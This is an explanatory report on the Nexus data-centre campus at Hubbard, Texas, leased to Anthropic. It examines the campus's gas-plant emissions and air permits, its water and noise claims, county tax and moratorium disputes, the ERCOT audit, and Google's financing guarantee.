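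At 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, supplying the full first phase with 1.17 gigawatts all year would emit about 4.9 million tonnes, roughly 15% of the 32 million tonnes that the study projects for Anthropic in 2028. The turbines in the pending application could emit nearly 22 million tonnes a year if all 5.2 gigawatts ran all year. For comparison, The Texas Tribune reported that the state has allowed GW Ranch, a project in Pecos County, to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year under the largest air-pollution permit in the country.

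By the same arithmetic, a steady 500 megawatts would use about $118 million of gas a year at an assumed price of $3 per million Btu. Each $1 increase in that price would add $39 million to the project's annual fuel cost.

### The air permits

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the state's air permits. Nexus told Hill County in February 2026 that it had its permits, although Baxtel still listed the plant's permit as pending in November. According to Thomas, who draws on Cleanview's daily checks of the state's permit database, Nexus had held the permit for its engines since June 2025. Its statement to the county was therefore true, but that permit covers only part of the plant now planned, and the pending permit is for the turbines.

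The county's residents could easily have taken the statement to cover everything. It is less clear whether Nexus had already applied for the turbines by then. It was describing a smaller campus at the time, and the engines alone would have supplied most of that campus's power.

#### The kinds of permit

Rose and Guerra (2026), in *Find Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers*, rank Texas construction permits by the emissions they allow. The lowest tier covers sources too small to need individual approval. Above it are permits by rule, standard permits, case-by-case minor permits and, at the top, federal major-source reviews. The most demanding of these reviews for a plant in an area with acceptable air quality is called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD).

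The dividing line is a plant's "potential to emit", the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. PSD review applies to most gas plants at 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant, such as nitrogen oxides or carbon monoxide, and to combined-cycle plants at 100 tons. A plant above 100 tons a year of a pollutant needs a federal operating permit, known as Title V.

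| Permit | What it involves | Probable use at Hubbard |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Meeting published conditions, with no individual public notice | Backup diesel generators |
| Standard permit | Registering under conditions that TCEQ has already set, often within weeks | The 24 engines |
| Minor New Source Review | An individual review, with at least 30 days for public comment | A possible alternative for the engines |
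| PSD | Air-quality modelling, the best available pollution controls and at least 30 days for comment | The GE turbines |

The last column is an inference, based for the engines on timing and size. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), TCEQ added a version of its standard permit for natural-gas engines in January 2025. Nexus got its permit five months later. A plant of this size could also plausibly stay below the major-source threshold. Running 490 megawatts all year produces about 4.3 million megawatt-hours, so a limit of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides works out to 0.12 pounds per megawatt-hour, which engines with good catalytic filters can approach.

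For 5.2 gigawatts of turbines, the same limit is 0.011 pounds. Gas turbines with catalytic controls typically emit several times that, so Nexus would need the major-source review unless it promised to run the turbines for only a small part of the year, which would defeat their purpose.

A similar Texas project, Fermi's planned gas plant for a data-centre campus near Amarillo, shows what the review involves. Fermi applied for a state permit, a PSD permit and a separate PSD permit for greenhouse gases, according to TCEQ's *Notice of Public Meeting and Notice of Application and Preliminary Decision* (2025). TCEQ held a public meeting and later answered objections in its 28-page *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment*. Federal law gives a state up to a year to decide once a PSD application is complete.

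#### What the engines may emit

The closest comparison is Misae Gas Power, which applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators, totalling 519 megawatts, at a data centre outside San Antonio. TCEQ approved them on 14 January. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that the permit allows 133 tons of fine particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. Scaling those figures to Nexus's 490 megawatts gives about 126 tons of particles and 9 tons of formaldehyde. Nexus's limits could differ a good deal, because its engines are about eight times larger than Misae's and come from a manufacturer with its own pollution controls.

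#### The pause and the January deadline

In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told TCEQ to pause all permits for data-centre projects. Six weeks later he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause until the state adopts stricter rules. TCEQ started approving permits again on 16 November, and Abbott remains governor until 19 January. In *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen objected to the timing and the lack of an announcement.

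OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County was in a similar position to Hubbard, with a first permit for 709 megawatts, less than half of what it needed. On 19 November its power supplier, VoltaGrid, received a replacement permit for 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas's follow-up article, *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). VoltaGrid's application was already well advanced when the pause began. Thomas considers the Nexus campus significantly more at risk.

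The permit schedule supports that view. If the turbines need a PSD permit, the public must have at least 30 days to comment. A comment period that opened after about 20 December would run past the end of Abbott's term. Hinojosa might still approve the turbines, but possibly under new conditions and after a long delay.

Thomas says construction at Hubbard is well under way. The permitted engines could probably power the first building. With two engines in reserve and a 2% loss, 24 engines supply about 440 megawatts, and Cleanview lists 400 megawatts for each building. The engines could not also power the second building, which Nexus expects to finish in January 2028. The turbines would need to be running by then, so Nexus has roughly a year to obtain the permit and to install and test the first turbines.

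If the permit were late, Nexus could switch to fuel cells or apply for fewer turbines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, delays elsewhere have led Oracle and Nebius projects to switch to fuel cells, which produce less pollution. Either option would probably cost Nexus more or power fewer chips.

#### Criticism of the quicker permits

Texas has no general law on where power plants may be built and no state equivalent of a federal environmental review, as the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* points out. In practice the air permit is the main state approval for a private power campus. Neighbours may have no other state proceeding in which to object, which makes the speed of the simpler permits more controversial.

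The public's chance to comment on a standard permit came when TCEQ wrote its general conditions, years before anyone proposed a particular plant. Permits by rule attract similar criticism. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that at least 38 Texas data centres had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. One critic told Floodlight that the rule was intended for a business with one to three backup generators, not 62.

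TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions, but wrote that it only issues permits that comply with the applicable requirements. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that the permits are unlawful, but it doesn't address the critics' main point that the requirements themselves suit much smaller sites. A better argument for standard permits is that the emission limits still bind the operator, and reviewing identical engines one site at a time may add delay without making any of them cleaner. However, a quick registration is less likely to include a study of how the combined exhaust of dozens of engines affects the people nearby.

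At Hubbard, this criticism applies mainly to the engines. The turbines, which would account for most of the plant's pollution, should face a much fuller review.

### How the power-purchase agreements work

Anthropic pays for space and electricity under separate contracts. The terms of its power-purchase agreements are not public, but agreements for a dedicated gas plant usually have two kinds of charge. A capacity payment covers the cost of building the plant and keeping it ready, and the customer owes it whether or not it uses the power. An energy payment covers each megawatt-hour delivered, most of which is fuel:

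fuel cost per megawatt-hour = heat rate × gas price

At a heat rate of 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour and a gas price of $3 per million Btu, fuel costs $27 per megawatt-hour. Many contracts pass the market price of gas through to the customer, who then bears the risk of price increases, but hold the plant's owner responsible for any gas burned beyond an agreed heat rate. If Anthropic agreed to a fixed price for electricity instead, Nexus would bear both risks.

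Because the power contract is separate from the lease, the plant has its own income. Lenders can assess it as a power project, and an owner could later sell it without selling the buildings. The two contracts can also set different performance standards. The plant's owner might owe Anthropic compensation for every hour of lost power, while the landlord's duties under the lease concern the building and its cooling. Google's guarantee covers some of the payments under both contracts.

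The drawback of separate contracts is that the building and the power plant may not be ready at the same time. Holbrook and colleagues warn that the tenant may then have to pay for a finished building that has no power, or for a power plant with nothing to supply. They are describing deals in which the landlord and the power company are separate businesses. Nexus is developing both at Hubbard, which makes it easier to tie the start of the rent to the start of the power. If the leases do that, Nexus and its lenders bear the cost of a late turbine permit. If they don't, Anthropic could owe rent on the second building from early 2028 without enough electricity to run it.

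## Water, noise, taxes and the powers of county and state

Hill County has had very little say over the Hubbard campus. Texas counties cannot zone land, and Hill County does not require building permits. Its best chance of getting binding promises on water and noise was to offer Nexus a tax break in return, but Nexus withdrew its request for one in April 2026. The state has far more power over data centres, but it uses that power mostly through air permits and grid connections, and Nexus has told regulators that its plant will not connect to the grid.

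### The water plan

Nexus intends to rely mainly on rain for water. At the Hubbard town hall in November 2025, Jerry Schafer, its director of regulatory affairs and community outreach, said studies showed that the site would capture 2 billion gallons a year. Nexus also has an agreement to take up to 100,000 gallons of treated wastewater a day from Hubbard's sewage plant. The backup is a well that the Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District has approved, The Lakelander reported.

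The rain figure is easy to check. An inch of rain on one acre is 27,154 gallons, and this part of Texas usually gets between 35 and 40 inches a year. At 37 inches:

2,000 acres × 37 inches × 27,154 gallons = 2.0 billion gallons

Nexus's figure therefore roughly equals all the rain that falls on 2,000 acres in an ordinary year. It probably describes rainfall on the site, not water that Nexus could use. Most rain on open land evaporates or soaks into the soil, where plants take it up. Even if Nexus collected rain from 2,900 acres, it would have to catch more than two-thirds of it to reach 2 billion gallons.

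The table gives a rough estimate of the usable amount. It assumes 100 acres of ponds, 200 acres of roofs and paving, and 15% runoff from the remaining land, a reasonable guess for clay grassland.

| Part of the site | Acres | Share of rain reaching the ponds | Million gallons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Roofs and paving | 200 | 90% | 181 |
| Grass and fields | 1,700 | 15% | 256 |
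| Evaporation from the ponds, at five feet a year | | | −163 |
| Left to use | | | 374 |

This is about 1 million gallons a day, less than a fifth of Nexus's figure. Nexus says it will use engineering to limit evaporation, perhaps by covering the ponds, but stopping evaporation entirely would raise the total to only about 537 million gallons. In a dry year, the supply would fall proportionally more than the rainfall, because dry soil absorbs a larger share of the rain. The law may also limit the supply. Texas landowners can generally keep rain that runs across their land, but once it reaches a stream it belongs to the state, and Nexus would need a water right to dam it for industrial use.

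Whether 1 million gallons a day is enough depends on how the campus cools its computers. Many data centres do this by evaporating water, which takes about half a gallon for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, the rain and effluent together would cool only about 100 megawatts of computing, roughly a tenth of what the first phase might run. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and gives off heat through large radiators, so it needs little water after the first filling. The rain plan is therefore plausible only if the campus uses closed-loop cooling. The Lakelander's accounts of the two meetings do not include the campus's water demand or the type of cooling.

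The effluent would be a small but steady source. Hubbard has about 1,400 residents, so 100,000 gallons a day could be most of its wastewater. In a drought, once the ponds ran low, Nexus would have to pump more groundwater from its well, just when its neighbours most depended on their own. Amy Teal, a resident who opposed the tax deal, raised the continuing Texas drought with county commissioners on 24 February, according to The Lakelander. Residents could judge their risk better from a pumping limit on the well than from the rainfall figure.

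Nexus has also tried taking water from the air. AirJoule's *Deployments and case studies* describes a full-scale machine that used waste heat to produce distilled water in Hubbard from late summer to December 2025, with Nexus and the city as partners. AirJoule considers the trial a success, but a demonstration by the machine's seller does not establish that the method could supply a campus.

### The noise promise

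Nexus said at the county's hearing on 10 February that it had surveyed existing noise levels and would design the campus to stay at or below 65 decibels, which it compared to a normal conversation.

The comparison is accurate for loudness but does not account for duration, since engines and cooling fans run all night. American regulators often use a day-night average that adds ten decibels to night-time noise, because people are trying to sleep. A constant 65 decibels is about 71 on that scale, and the federal housing department treats anything above 65 as normally unacceptable for new homes.

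The promise also depends on where Nexus measures the noise, and the Lakelander's report does not give a measuring point. Sound from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. A level of 65 decibels 1,000 feet from the engines would fall to around 45 two miles away, before allowing for absorption by air and ground. That is fairly quiet, although people might hear it on a still night in the country. A level of 65 decibels at a neighbour's house would be much more disruptive.

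It is unclear who could enforce Nexus's 65-decibel noise limit. Texas disorderly-conduct law presumes that noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, far louder than the limit. A neighbour could sue for nuisance, but that is slow and expensive. The county could have written the limit into a tax agreement and withdrawn the tax break if Nexus exceeded it.

Besides noise, residents at the February hearing asked about emissions and jobs. One speaker told KXXV in April that she worried about asthma and heart conditions among people living near the campus. Others distrusted the process. Teal asked why Nexus's town hall had not allowed recording, and wanted the county to wait until the company held one that allowed it. A Nexus representative replied that he did not know who had asked for the ban, and that the company was holding regular town halls, the first of which drew 250 people.

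Some people in Hubbard have already benefited. B106's *Data Center Construction Boom Breathes New Life Into Local Eateries* describes a pizza restaurant that gained customers from the construction crews and hired recent graduates for the summer. That extra business could fade when the crews leave, but the noise would continue for as long as the plant runs.

### The tax talks

On 10 February 2026 the commissioners court, the five-member body that governs the county, created a reinvestment zone covering the site. Texas law requires a zone before a county can negotiate an abatement, but the zone itself does not lower anyone's taxes. An abatement is an agreement not to tax some of a property's value for up to ten years.

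Nexus wanted a ten-year payment in lieu of taxes, under which a company pays agreed sums instead of the ordinary tax bill. Megan Claydon, its senior vice president of finance and commercial, had told the November town hall that this would give both sides predictable figures. She said Nexus was not looking for "a free ride" and was seeking no tax incentives from any other body. A fixed bill is particularly useful to a company about to borrow billions of dollars, because lenders can include it in their forecasts.

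The two sides never published the proposed payments, so the amount the county would have given up is unknown. For example, a county tax rate of 40 cents per $100 would bring in $1.6 million a year from a building valued at $400 million, the declared cost of HB1. Anthropic's chips would also be taxable and could easily be worth more than the buildings that hold them.

Opponents argued that the county had no reason to give a tax break to a project that would be built anyway. Teal told the commissioners that Nexus intended to build with or without one. Jeff Mashburn, who has worked on energy projects and data centres, said the closed negotiations gave residents no say. Before the county considered any abatement, he also wanted Nexus to explain its water supply and how an electrical fault at the plant might affect the wider grid.

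On 7 April, eleven days after the Financial Times named Anthropic as the tenant, Judge Brassell announced that Nexus had "walked away from the negotiating table". Nexus gave the county no reason, and Brassell suggested that the county's negotiating tactics might have been responsible, The Lakelander reported. With a tenant as large as Anthropic, Nexus may have decided that a tax break was not worth further delay and public argument, although nobody at the company has said so. Construction continued, which supports Teal's argument that Nexus did not need the abatement.

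Commissioner Jim Holcomb had mixed feelings about the withdrawal. He had consistently voted against abatements, but told KXXV that the county had hoped to use this one to reduce the effects on nearby communities. Other county judges had made the same argument for abatements to Brassell, who was not persuaded because past agreements in Hill County and elsewhere had done little to protect residents.

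On 24 April the commissioners repealed the county's guidelines for negotiating tax abatements. The guidelines had set the opening offer to data centres at a 100% abatement. Brassell called that a bad negotiating tactic and, according to The Lakelander, said of the developers, "They're coming anyway." Until the county adopts new guidelines, it cannot negotiate an abatement with any company.

The commissioners disagreed about how much the county would gain from taxing data centres in full. Brassell expected the data centres to enlarge the tax base and lower residents' bills. Holcomb warned that the state's 3.5% cap on yearly revenue growth would force the county to cut its tax rate, leaving revenue flat while a growing population needed more roads and emergency services. He may be too pessimistic, because the state's formula exempts new construction from the cap in its first year on the tax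 roll. The county can therefore collect the extra revenue and include it in the base for later years. But if commissioners cut the rate enough to keep revenue level, residents' bills would fall and the county would have no extra money for roads.

Road damage has already begun. Commissioner Scotty Hawkins said traffic from a wind farm, a solar farm and data-centre construction was so heavy in his precinct that he had trouble spreading rock on the roads.

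### Why the county could not refuse the project

A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution and legislature give it. Cities can zone land and decide what owners build there, but counties generally cannot, and the Nexus site is just outside Hubbard's city limits. In a resolution on data centres, Caldwell County explained the same restriction to its residents and opposed cooling systems that use large amounts of water, though it had no power to ban them.

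Brassell had confirmed in a letter to another developer, RCM Hill, that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit, only a permit for on-site septic systems. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) quotes the letter as evidence that the company could build without county approval.

Developers do not have to tell the county about their plans. Brassell told The Texas Tribune that he knew of at least eight data-centre projects because he had heard about farmers selling their land. In February he had known of only one active project, Nexus's, and one other proposal.

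In an April resolution, the county asked state lawmakers for stricter rules and more local authority. The commissioners also supported hiring a fire marshal, because much of the county relies on volunteer fire departments, which residents feared could not handle a fire at a large industrial site. Hiring a marshal could be one of the county's more useful steps, given the campus's diesel tanks, batteries and gas plant.

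### The moratorium of May 2026

On 12 May, after nearly four hours of public comment, the commissioners voted 3–2 to stop new data centres for up to a year. Holcomb and Larry Crumpton voted for the moratorium, Hawkins and Martin Lake voted against, and Brassell broke the tie. The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026) describes it as apparently the first countywide moratorium of its kind in Texas. The moratorium applied outside city limits and covered large batteries, power plants and data centres over 1,000 square feet.

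The immediate cause was a proposed 300-acre development near Hillsboro by Provident Data Centers, not the Nexus campus. Holcomb said the county needed time to study the effects on public health and safety, and that developers were arriving too fast for it to keep up. Brassell wanted the vote to push the state to regulate data centres or let counties do it. Developers' representatives replied that their projects would bring money for schools and roads.

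Hawkins also wanted to stop the data centres, but thought the moratorium was illegal. County Attorney David Holmes also thought it was illegal. He cited a state attorney general's opinion on solar farms and pointed out that state law gives cities, but not counties, a limited power to impose moratoriums. Even a city could have stopped development for only two three-month periods.

Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic. He told The Texas Tribune that the county was on "good grounds" because the moratorium had an end date and a public-health purpose, though he agreed that Texas had no good test case. Holmes had the better argument, because a county needs the legal power to impose a restriction, and an end date and a health purpose only help show that the restriction is reasonable.

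#### The lawsuit and the repeal

RCM Hill sued in federal court on 27 May. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, at an average of roughly $100,000 an acre, for a 1,235-megawatt data centre called Project Aquila. The county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre. RCM Hill argued that without the right to build a data centre, its contracts were worth less than nothing.

RCM Hill's more urgent problem was getting a grid connection. To stay in ERCOT's current review of large projects, a developer had to state that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. Brassell's letter had allowed RCM Hill to make that statement. The company said the moratorium now prevented it from doing so by the 10 July deadline, and that missing the review would delay the project by a year or more. Nexus was much less exposed to this risk because its campus was not waiting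 for a grid connection.

RCM Hill demanded $100 million in damages, and on 4 June the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist that asks developers about water, traffic, noise and economic effects, and requires them to notify nearby residents. Brassell told Goldenstein that the checklist was on firmer legal ground, and that the moratorium had driven away some of the less honest projects. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* explains that the repeal did not end the lawsuit, because RCM Hill claimed that the harm began the day the commissioners voted for the moratorium.

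Other counties have faced similar pressure. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, found that developers' legal challenges were hampering several communities' efforts to slow construction. Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium after state Senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general to investigate any county that passed one. In July, however, a judge dismissed a suit by developers seeking automatic approval of two Hood County projects, according to Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*. The ruling left the county free to continue reviewing the projects, a much smaller power than banning them.

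#### Could it have stopped Nexus?

The moratorium exempted existing projects, and The Lakelander reported that it would not affect the Nexus site. FOX 26 Houston's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026) also mentions the exemption for projects under construction. By the day of the vote, crews had been preparing the site for six months, and HB1's registered start date had passed four months earlier.

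It is less clear whether the exemption covered HB2, because its registered start date was 30 June, seven weeks after the vote. If the exemption applied to the whole campus, HB2 was exempt. If the county treated each building as a separate project, Nexus might have had to wait until May 2027 to start building, and an 18-month build would then have finished in November 2028 instead of January 2028. The same uncertainty applied to the turbines that Nexus still had to add to its power plant.

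Nexus would have had good arguments for treating the campus as one project. In February it had presented four buildings and a plant to the county as a single development, and the site work served all of them. The county could have blocked the separate Bastion campus to the north much more easily. The repeal came 26 days before HB2's registered start, so nobody had to settle the question.

### The governor's audit

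In June 2026, Governor Abbott told the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. His reasons were that data centres should lower household electricity costs, leave enough water for communities and respect neighbourhoods (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

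On 3 August, Abbott (2026) went further and ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in ERCOT's connection process before approving any more. ERCOT was considering about 474 gigawatts of connection requests, more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on its grid. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the total.

Much of the projected demand will never exist, because developers often apply for several sites and build on one, and some have neither land nor customers. Fivefold growth is therefore less likely, but there is more reason for an audit, since ERCOT cannot plan power lines sensibly without knowing which projects are real.

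#### What ERCOT is checking

The audit begins with Batch Zero, a one-time study of about 300 projects that each want at least 75 megawatts. ERCOT used to study such requests individually. In Batch Zero it studies them together, to work out which new lines they need and how much power each can have. It places projects in three groups:

- those with enough completed studies to proceed
- those that Batch Zero must study
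- those that must wait for a later batch

Developers have to prove that they control their sites, show orders or delivery schedules for major equipment, and post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT staff will visit projects that are close to starting. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that ERCOT had already planned similar checks for later in the study, so the directive mainly brought them forward. RCM Hill's deposit would be $61.75 million, enough to discourage a developer from reserving power it does not expect to use.

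In a second set of questions, on effects on communities, Abbott asked about tax breaks, water, cooling, noise, traffic, ownership and how much electricity each project would generate itself. He did so partly because many operators had ignored an earlier state survey of water and power use, which only 28 companies answered. This time, a project that does not respond can lose its place in the queue.

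The community questions also go to projects between 25 and 75 megawatts. In April, ERCOT counted about 157 of these, with a combined demand of almost 8,800 megawatts (Utility Dive, 2026). Adding the data centres in Batch Zero gives a number consistent with the total in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026). ERCOT published the questions on 18 September (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*).

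#### The timetable

Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commission in August that ERCOT aimed to file its report by 10 December 2026. He also said ERCOT would miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study and did not yet have a new date. Seventeen large projects, with an eventual demand of about 6.6 gigawatts, had passed every earlier test but could not switch on until they had gone through the audit.

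ERCOT still appeared to be on schedule in early December. The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that the audit was expected in the week of 7 December. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor, will make most of the decisions about how to respond to the findings. During the campaign she criticised the audit as a late response that did not use all of the governor's powers.

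### Whether the audit covers a self-powered campus

The audit probably does not cover Hubbard. Abbott's order applies to data centres "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process", and ERCOT will refuse to connect those that fail. Nexus has shown no sign of applying for a connection.

The order could be read more broadly. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) summarizes it as requiring the audit to finish before "any data center project moves forward", and that summary does not mention the grid. Abbott also requested information from "each data center project", including how much of its own power it would generate. Taken alone, that question could apply to Hubbard better than to almost any other site in Texas.

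Lawyers who have analysed the directive read it more narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concludes that it is not a moratorium on building data centres, and describes ERCOT sending its questions to projects seeking grid connection. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects* also describe an audit of projects in the connection process. The question about on-site power makes sense on this reading, because many projects in the queue plan to generate some of their electricity and take the rest from the grid.

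The narrower reading also fits the state's reasons for the audit. Abbott's main concern was that new demand could make the grid unstable, and a campus with no grid connection cannot overload it. His concerns about water and noise apply just as much to Hubbard, but he gave ERCOT no way to penalise a project that does not need its approval. His separate pause on air permits did affect Nexus.

#### Senate Bill 6 and a later grid connection

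If Nexus asked to connect 75 megawatts or more of demand to the grid, it would have to follow Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025. The law requires such customers to show that they control their sites, pay for connection studies and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. Batch Zero's checks build on these requirements.

The law also requires a large customer that connects after 2025 to have equipment that allows its utility to cut its supply during a grid emergency. If the customer has backup generation for at least half its demand, ERCOT can order it to run those generators or use less power. These rules would burden Hubbard less than most data centres, because its own power plant could keep the chips running while the grid supply was off.

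Under a further rule, the commission must approve any deal in which a data centre buys power directly from a plant that already serves the grid, since diverting the plant's output would leave less electricity for everyone else. Hubbard's plant is new and has never supplied the grid, so the rule should not apply to it.

Even a small backup line could bring Nexus under the law. ERCOT generally classes a site by the combined peak demand of the facilities behind its connection, which may be much greater than the amount the owner plans to import. A 20-megawatt line to a campus using more than a gigawatt could bring the whole campus into the process, unless Nexus kept the equipment on that line electrically separate. Nexus missed Batch Zero, so it would also have to wait for a later batch.

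Lawmakers could extend the rules to off-grid campuses when they meet in January 2027. Abbott said the audit's findings would inform that session, and Hill County has already asked for more local control. New development rules usually exempt projects already under way, so a change in 2027 would be more likely to affect Bastion or the later phases at Hubbard than the buildings Anthropic has leased.

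## How Google's guarantee supports the lease

Nexus needed lenders to build at Hubbard, though it did not need the county's consent. Google's guarantee made it easier for banks to lend about $15 billion to a project that depends on a young AI company's payments.

### Why the lenders wanted a guarantee

A developer usually signs a tenant before borrowing against the rent. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that works on these deals, treats the credit rating of a data-centre bond as essentially a rating of the lease. Good drafting can improve the rating, but the tenant's credit and any guarantee limit how high it can go. Rating agencies mostly ignore renewal options, because the tenant can decline them, so the first term has to be long enough to repay most or all of the debt.

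The lease's length makes a young tenant risky. A company with a 3% chance of failing in any given year has a 37% chance of failing at some point in a 15-year lease. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance over 15 years is 1.5%.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could give up the lease, and American law would cap Nexus's claim for future rent at between one and three years' worth. Nexus would also have to share whatever money was left with other creditors. A solvent guarantor generally cannot use that cap, so a guarantee can protect many years of rent that Nexus could not recover from Anthropic.

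Anthropic apparently still had no investment-grade rating in December 2026, a month after its shares began trading. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will back Anthropic's rent at a Kentucky campus until Anthropic gets one. Without a more creditworthy company guaranteeing the rent at Hubbard, Nexus would probably have had to pay more interest, borrow less or raise much more money from shareholders.

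### The terms reported in July 2026

Dunya News puts Google's guarantee of Anthropic's four leases and power-purchase agreements at billions of dollars, but the exact amount is not public. *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief from 第一财经, cites a single source as saying that Google is providing only as much support as the banks required to complete the loan.

The banks probably require Google to guarantee much less than everything Anthropic owes. They need enough to cover interest and repayments, and have no reason to insist that Google also protect Nexus's profit. For example, repaying $15 billion in equal instalments over 15 years, at an assumed 6.5% interest, takes about $1.6 billion a year. If Anthropic's yearly payments came to $2.2 billion, Google might guarantee only the $1.6 billion. The guarantee could also start late or end early.

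It matters that Google's guarantee includes the power contracts because the campus has no grid connection. If Google guaranteed only the rent and Anthropic failed, the power plant would lose its income, and another tenant couldn't use the buildings without the plant.

Google is expected to receive a stake of about 20% in the project as a fee. It is unclear whether Google holds the stake yet.

### If Anthropic pays on time, pays late or defaults

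The Hubbard contract is not public. The closest published equivalent dates from August 2025, when Google backed two Fluidstack leases at a New York campus owned by TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centres. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American securities regulator, includes the form of the agreement.

| Situation | What would happen at Hubbard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
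| Anthropic pays on time | Anthropic pays the project, which pays its running costs and senior lenders, then the holding-company lenders, then its owners | The payments and the ranking of the loans come from press reports; the rest is usual practice |
| Anthropic pays late | Google may pay for Anthropic and keep the lease alive | Inferred from the New York contract |
| Anthropic defaults | Google covers the guaranteed payments | Press reports |
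| Anthropic defaults and cannot recover | Google takes over the leases, or pays a fee to end them | Inferred from the New York contract |
| Nexus never finishes a building | Google probably owes nothing on that building's lease | Inferred from the New York contract |

If Anthropic always pays on time, the guarantee costs Google nothing, and Google's stake entitles it to about a fifth of what the project earns after paying its lenders.

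If rent is late, the New York contract requires the landlord to notify Google before ending the lease. Google then has 15 days to declare that it will pay, and 30 days from receiving a correct invoice to pay. At this stage Google may pay but does not have to. A similar clause at Hubbard would let Anthropic get through a short cash shortage without losing its buildings, although Anthropic would normally have to repay Google.

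If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or remains in default, Google has 30 days to check the facts. It must then pay the overdue rent and become the tenant for the rest of the lease, unless the first six years have passed or the equipment in the building would use less than half the agreed power. In either of those cases, Google can instead pay a termination fee and let the landlord end the lease. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also postpone the decision.

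The termination fee goes into an account that Google, the landlord and the lenders agree on, and it buys Google part of the landlord company:

Google's share = termination fee ÷ total cost of developing the site

A $3 billion fee on a $12 billion site would therefore give Google a quarter of the company.

The New York guarantee for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins, after the landlord has finished the building. If the same terms applied at Hubbard, Google would not protect the lenders until Nexus delivered HB1, around October 2027 according to the registered dates. Until then, Nexus and its lenders would bear the cost if a contractor failed or a turbine permit came late.

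### What Google could do with the buildings

Google could use the campus itself. Anthropic plans to fill it with TPUs, which Google already runs in its own data centres, so the buildings should need little conversion. Google has another gas-powered campus in Texas. Google could instead sublet the space, perhaps to a reorganised Anthropic at a lower rent. Alphabet's October 2026 quarterly filing describes rights to use or sublet the space covered by its guarantees, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*.

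Google would not automatically get the chips along with the leases, because Anthropic financed them separately through Broadcom. In New York, TeraWulf signed further agreements that let companies that provided equipment for the site correct Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. If Broadcom or its lenders have similar rights at Hubbard, one of them could do the same. If they removed the chips instead, Google would have to supply its own before the buildings could earn anything.

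### Loan, rent guarantee or debt guarantee?

Google's support has been described as three different legal obligations. In March, The Energy Mag expected Google to provide construction financing. In July, the support was described as a guarantee of rent and power payments. In August, The Next Web, following Bloomberg, reported that Google was guaranteeing the senior debt.

| Google's role | Whom it would owe | When it would pay | Main risk |
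|---|---|---|---|
| Construction lender | Nexus, under the loan agreement | At the start, as building proceeds | Nexus cannot finish or repay |
| Guarantor of rent and power payments | The landlord and the plant's owner | When Anthropic defaults | Anthropic fails |
| Guarantor of the senior debt | The banks | When the project misses a loan payment, whatever the cause | Anthropic fails, or the project does |

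If the power plant broke down for a year, Anthropic might be entitled to stop paying rent even if it were financially healthy. A rent guarantor usually owes no more than the tenant does, so Google would probably owe nothing, and the banks would have to seek repayment from Nexus. If Google had guaranteed the debt instead of the rent, it would have to pay the banks.

The July version is the most likely to be correct, because it is the most detailed and Tolomia cites both CNBC and Reuters for Google's backing of Anthropic's obligations. The August wording may be shorthand, since any rent Google pays would go mostly to the senior lenders.

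The expected credit rating also points to a limited guarantee. Bloomberg reported in August that Nexus might replace the bank debt with high-yield bonds. Debt that Google guaranteed without conditions would be nearly as safe as Google's own bonds and should easily earn an investment-grade rating. Clifford Chance finds that bonds become high-yield when support from a large technology company is capped, absent or delayed until the rent starts. The Swedish article *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) was already calling the Hubbard debt junk in August, although Nexus still had to obtain a rating.

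The March description may reflect an earlier plan. It may also have been a loose way of saying that Google would help Nexus borrow.

### What the guarantee is worth

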